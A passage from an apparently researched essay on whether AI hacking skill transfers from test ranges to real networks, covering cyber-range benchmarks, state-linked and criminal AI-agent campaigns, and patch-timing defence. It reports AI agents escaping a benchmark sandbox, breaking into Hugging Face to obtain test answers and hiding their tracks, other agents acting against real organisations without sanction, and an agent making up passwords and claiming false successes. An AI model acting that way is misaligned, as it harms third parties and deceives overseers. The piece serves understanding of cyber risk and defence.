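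On real products, Astra solved 38 percent of the challenges and Sol 15 percent. Astra found zero-days in a widely used database system, in a browser's JavaScript engine and on an up-to-date phone. For the browser test, Irregular had switched off one of the browser's protective layers, and a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to get past it. Irregular concludes that Astra's ability did not extend to fully hardened targets.

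The difficulty labels are only a rough guide. They are Irregular's predictions of how hard each challenge would be, and both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones. But neither model solved any Elite challenge, so those do seem to be harder.

The evasion result fits the objection well. Astra was much better than Sol at the tasks with a clear finish, but only one point better at staying hidden. On the other short tasks, Sol was already close to 100 percent, which might have left Astra little room to improve. There was more room at evasion, where Astra still failed almost half the time.

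This is still weak evidence, mainly because there are so few tasks. Astra solved 20 of the 22 short tasks at least once and never failed at the other two kinds, so the two tasks it never solved must have been evasion tasks. If there were seven evasion tasks and each model made ten attempts at each, luck alone could shift the gap between the models by up to about 17 points, enough to easily mask a real improvement. The comparison also covers only two models from one company.

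Irregular doesn't describe how it scores evasion, but it reports success rates, so it must have some way of deciding whether an attempt went unnoticed. If a program decides, developers could train on evasion much as they train on flags, and something else must explain the flat score. One possible cause is low demand. Many customers pay for a model that finds flaws in their code, but hardly any legitimate customer needs one that hides from security software, so OpenAI may not have trained for it.

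CyScenarioBench also points the other way. Its monitoring reacts to the attacker, yet Astra's average success was more than double Sol's, and Astra completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once. An agent can evidently get much better at operating against some kinds of defense without getting better at Irregular's evasion tasks.

### Networks that fight back

Two research groups have built ranges with more active defences. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes eight company-like networks with 156 machines in total. Some have antivirus software, and some have honeypots, which are decoy machines that legitimate users have no reason to touch, so any visit reveals an intruder. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best of the six AI systems tested. Starting from a foothold, it completed 31.7 percent of the tasks inside the networks, or 46.3 percent with concrete hints.

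The systems sometimes altered their attacks to get past a machine's defences, but they also entered honeypots and left signs that could alert defenders. The scores don't show how much of the failure the defences caused, since the systems also missed parts of the target and lost track during long chains of steps.

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of defence by running an attacking agent on the same networks with and without an AI defender that could tighten security, watch for intruders and respond. On two test networks of 6 and 30 machines, the attacker captured every flag when there was no defender and none against the best defensive set-up. In a military intelligence exercise, the defender reduced the number of machines the attacker took from all 16 to none. In an exercise modelled on a company, the attacker still got in, but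 it took 45 percent fewer machines and advanced at a third of the speed.

Detecting an intruder was not enough to stop it. In the company exercise, a smaller model in the defender's role detected the attacker ten times faster than the leading model did. But the smaller model didn't change the stolen passwords, and it locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defender.

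These results support the objection more strongly than Irregular's evasion score does, because only the defender changed between runs. But runs on the two test networks lasted an hour, whereas a real attacker can wait for weeks. The strongest set-up gave the defender full control of every machine, which few companies would give an AI today. The researchers also work for companies that sell AI security tools and cyber ranges. The experiments date from April 2026, before GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show how the newest attackers would fare against the newest defenders.

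AI seems able to break into real networks that nobody is actively defending. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite an earlier study in which an AI system called ARTEMIS did a penetration test of a university network with 8,000 machines and outperformed nine of the ten human participants. The network wasn't built for practice, so the result is some evidence that skill carries over to unfamiliar systems. But a penetration test has the owner's permission, which removes most of the danger of getting caught.

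### AI agents against real organisations

Despite this objection, AI agents have already broken into real organisations. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025) lists technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies among the targets. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in only a handful of times per target.

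Defences blocked most of the attacks, but a few succeeded, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic uncovers first large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* notes that nobody outside Anthropic had confirmed who was responsible and that the Chinese embassy called the accusation "unfounded speculation".

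During the campaign, the AI sometimes claimed successes it had not achieved, for example by making up passwords. The hackers therefore had to do "careful validation of all claimed results", according to Anthropic's report, as quoted in Blaze Media's *'Unprecedented': AI company documents startling discovery after thwarting 'sophisticated' cyberattack*. A program would have caught the false claims within seconds in a sandbox, but on live targets the hackers had to check the results themselves, which slowed them down.

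In July 2026, OpenAI was running its agents on the ExploitGym benchmark when they got out of their sandbox and, without being told to, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SlashGear's *Google Issues Ominous Warning* reports that the agents were after the answers to the test and tried to cover their tracks. METR investigated in August and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked.

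Joshua Saxe, who used to lead AI security work at Meta, told ChinaTalk that the models had escaped twice before within OpenAI, and that the company believed it had solved the problem. As far as he could tell, nobody was monitoring the agents, and basic precautions would have stopped them. Hugging Face eventually discovered the intrusion despite the agents' attempt to conceal it. Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* reports that California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI, which rejects his allegations.

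In the same month, some of the agents AISI was testing took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations", according to its *Incident Report*. Here too, people watching a network noticed something wrong, when AISI's security team saw unusual data transfers leaving the research systems on 28 July. The agents had open internet access and some of their safety filters were off, so they were working under looser conditions than ordinary users get.

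Criminals and spies had their own agents by the autumn. NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, a Reuters report, describes a hacker whose agents worked for hours without supervision. Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge, who watched them work, had assumed that such agents would need at least some. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) covers two campaigns in which people directed the agents more. The security company CrowdStrike found one, by a group it calls Vapor Panda, and its competitor Kaspersky found the other. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes a fourth campaign, which Google's analysts discovered on an unprotected server.

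| Campaign | Targets | Scale | What people did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone Chinese-speaking hacker | Online shops in the US, Canada, Australia and Japan | Over 1,200 sites | Wrote fewer than 100 characters of instructions | Over 100 companies breached |
| Vapor Panda | Foreign ministries, and defence, chip and telecom companies | Over 200 organisations in 11 days | Chose targets and intervened at decision points | Nine confirmed intrusions |
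| Unnamed group found by Kaspersky | Schools and universities in Africa and Latin America | Several countries | Broke in by hand, then handed over to the AI | Control of the main administrator accounts in three to four days |
| Operator found by Google | French media, entertainment and education sites | Not reported | Set up the system, which then ran by itself | Data stolen from victims |

In September, Google's analysts had not yet seen criminals use a fully autonomous attack system, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). Two months later they had found one that picked out flaws, wrote exploits and launched them without human involvement. They now expect sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google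 Warns*. Google sells a product to defend against such attacks, so it has some financial interest in the warning.

Fagerland estimated that the lone hacker's campaign used about $5,000 worth of computing, or roughly $50 for each company breached. A successful break-in typically took the agents about 23 hours.

### Whether easy targets answer the objection

These campaigns refute the strongest version of the objection, that skill learned in a sandbox doesn't work at all outside it. The targets were real and unfamiliar, and nobody could reset them. Fagerland, who has worked in security for almost three decades, was impressed by how the agents found a way into one large company after its main website had withstood their attacks.

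But the campaigns mostly avoided the hard parts of a real operation. The lone hacker's agents got into about one site in twelve. At that rate, a criminal who doesn't care which company they breach has a 93 percent chance of getting into at least one of any thirty, while someone who wants to get into one particular company has an 8 percent chance. Having many targets helps the criminal as the reset button helps the developer, because a failure at one shop matters little when there are a thousand more to try.

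Some of the break-ins were also shallow. The farm equipment maker Deere had no indication that the intruder had reached sensitive information. The appliance company SharkNinja said the site contained only product support information, and the engine maker Cummins was investigating a site run by a contractor. Reuters couldn't establish how much data the hacker took. Other campaigns did more harm. In one in September, AI agents helped to breach 25 companies and steal at least 600,000 credit card records, according to NDTV.

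The agents also did not hide well. Google's analysts write that the current attack tools "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traces that make them easier to catch. Kaspersky found that AI-assisted attacks do not yet create fundamentally new problems for detection, because the AI runs on the attacker's side and the actions on the victim's machines are familiar. Saxe says that models can now carry out a whole intrusion but not "in a very stealthy way", though he thinks they might be able to a year from now.

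This evidence is biased toward careless hackers, however. Fagerland and Google could study these hackers because the hackers had left their own servers open to the internet. A careful operator whose agents stayed hidden would not appear in any of these reports, so the reports show that many AI-run attacks are noisy but not that all of them are.

Attackers also don't have to be stealthy where nobody is looking. CrowdStrike notes that detection helps only where an organisation has installed it, and that Vapor Panda's operators looked for the gaps. A regional bank with a forgotten printer is at risk even from an intruder whom a good security team would quickly catch.

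Most of these attackers weren't using the strongest AI, either. Vapor Panda's agents ran mainly on DeepSeek, and the lone hacker seems to have combined DeepSeek with Claude Code. So the results are a poor guide to what GPT-6.2 Astra could do without its safeguards, and Zero Energy suggests it could do much more.

The objection still applies to well-defended organisations. AI can already break into many poorly defended ones with little or no human help, but no published result shows it getting into a well-defended organisation of the attacker's choosing and staying there unnoticed. Experiments with AI defenders suggest that a good response makes this much harder. Few people can do it either, and the best human teams may also do worse against AI defenders than they used to.

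### Defenders have the same models

A second objection is that defenders can use the same AI. They can search their own programs for flaws before an attacker does, and watch their networks more closely than any human team could. This counts more against the danger of AI hacking than against the forecast that AI will surpass people at it, since a better-defended target is harder for human specialists too. Saxe describes current AI as superhuman at finding bugs, and thinks it has helped defenders more than attackers so far.

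Defenders have found many flaws. In August 2025, the seven teams in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge found 54 flaws in their target software with four hours of computing. The same month, Google announced that its Big Sleep system had found dozens in open-source projects. Both examples come from Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*. A year later the numbers were much larger. Saxe says that a Google team found and fixed thousands of bugs, in Chrome as he recalls, apparently before attackers could use them, and that defenders as a whole have fixed tens of thousands.

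The search also works on running systems. In a two-week exercise, AISI used several leading models to look for mistakes in a test copy of its own research platform. It found and fixed several, including one in its cloud set-up that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

Saxe also expects AI to help defenders with monitoring. Detection tools produce more suspicious signals than people can follow up, and by his account even the largest technology companies have only dozens or scores of people doing this work. Tens of thousands of AI agents could investigate every signal. That would make today's AI intruders easier to catch, because they trigger many signals and go unnoticed only if nobody has time to investigate. Saxe has a stake in this, as he recently co-founded a security company.

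### The wait between a patch and its installation

A fix protects people only after they install it. Finding flaws is now so fast that the later steps hold defenders back, as the backlog of unpatched flaws from Anthropic's Project Glasswing shows.

A published patch also helps attackers, because anyone can compare the old program with the new one and see what changed, which hints at how to attack people who haven't updated yet. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* reports that Google's analysts think AI handles already patched flaws especially well, because the relevant material is limited, whereas a search for zero-days has to cover much more.

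Attacks can begin soon after a flaw becomes public. Two flaws in PaperCut, a system for managing printers, became public in 2026. Four days later, a campaign that probably used AI was under way against hundreds of organisations, according to IT-Administrator's *Google warnt*.

An organisation that keeps the same update schedule can become much more exposed if attackers get faster at turning patches into attacks. As a rough calculation, assume that it installs updates once a month and that patches come out at random times in between. If attackers need 25 days to turn a patch into an attack, the organisation has already updated five times out of six, and its average exposure is about 10 hours per flaw. If they need four days, it is still vulnerable 87 percent of the time when the attacks begin, and its average exposure is about 11 days, roughly 27 times as long.

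John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, says attackers mostly still go after known, unfixed flaws, but much faster and on a larger scale. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* quotes him as urging defenders to use AI agents too, or risk falling behind.

Zero-day exploits may be becoming more common. Google counted an average of 8 a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026, but 22 in August 2026 alone. One month is too little to establish a trend, and the reports don't attribute the jump to AI. If the increase lasts, it would weaken Saxe's case, which relies partly on attackers having made little use of AI's ability to find new flaws.

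AI also wastes defenders' time with attacks that don't work. After patches for two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, came out on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online. None of them worked, but the security community had to test every one because whoever posted them apparently hadn't. Being able to test whether an exploit works is also what makes it so easy to train AI to hack.

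### Whom the balance favours

Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on security, is more pessimistic than Saxe. In the October 2025 essay that cites the DARPA results, he, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron argue that attackers have long had the advantage and that AI could tip the balance completely. They think people no longer have the time they relied on to patch a flaw after it becomes public. In their view, an AI can be dangerous without being more skilled than a person if it is better in speed, scale, scope or sophistication.

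They also claimed that AI agents "now rival and sometimes surpass even elite human hackers in sophistication". Their evidence didn't fully support this, as it consisted mostly of flaws found in large numbers and attacks that AI had made quicker and easier. Their claims about speed and scale were better supported, and the campaigns a year later fit what they expected.

Saxe and Schneier disagree less than it seems, because they have different defenders in mind. A browser maker can run every AI tool on its code before release and then update its users' copies automatically, so it benefits from being able to search for flaws before attackers do. A regional hospital network runs other people's software, and Saxe observes that its whole security staff may be one IT person and a colleague who has picked up some security. It can't repair the software and may not be able to update it quickly. AI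 could make the browser maker safer and the hospital network less safe.

As a possible remedy, Schneier and his co-authors speculate that organisations could have AI agents find and patch flaws in the products they buy, without waiting for the manufacturer. A machine can run the usual checks on such a patch, but it is harder to say whether the patch will work with everything else on the network, or who is liable if it stops a hospital's equipment from working.
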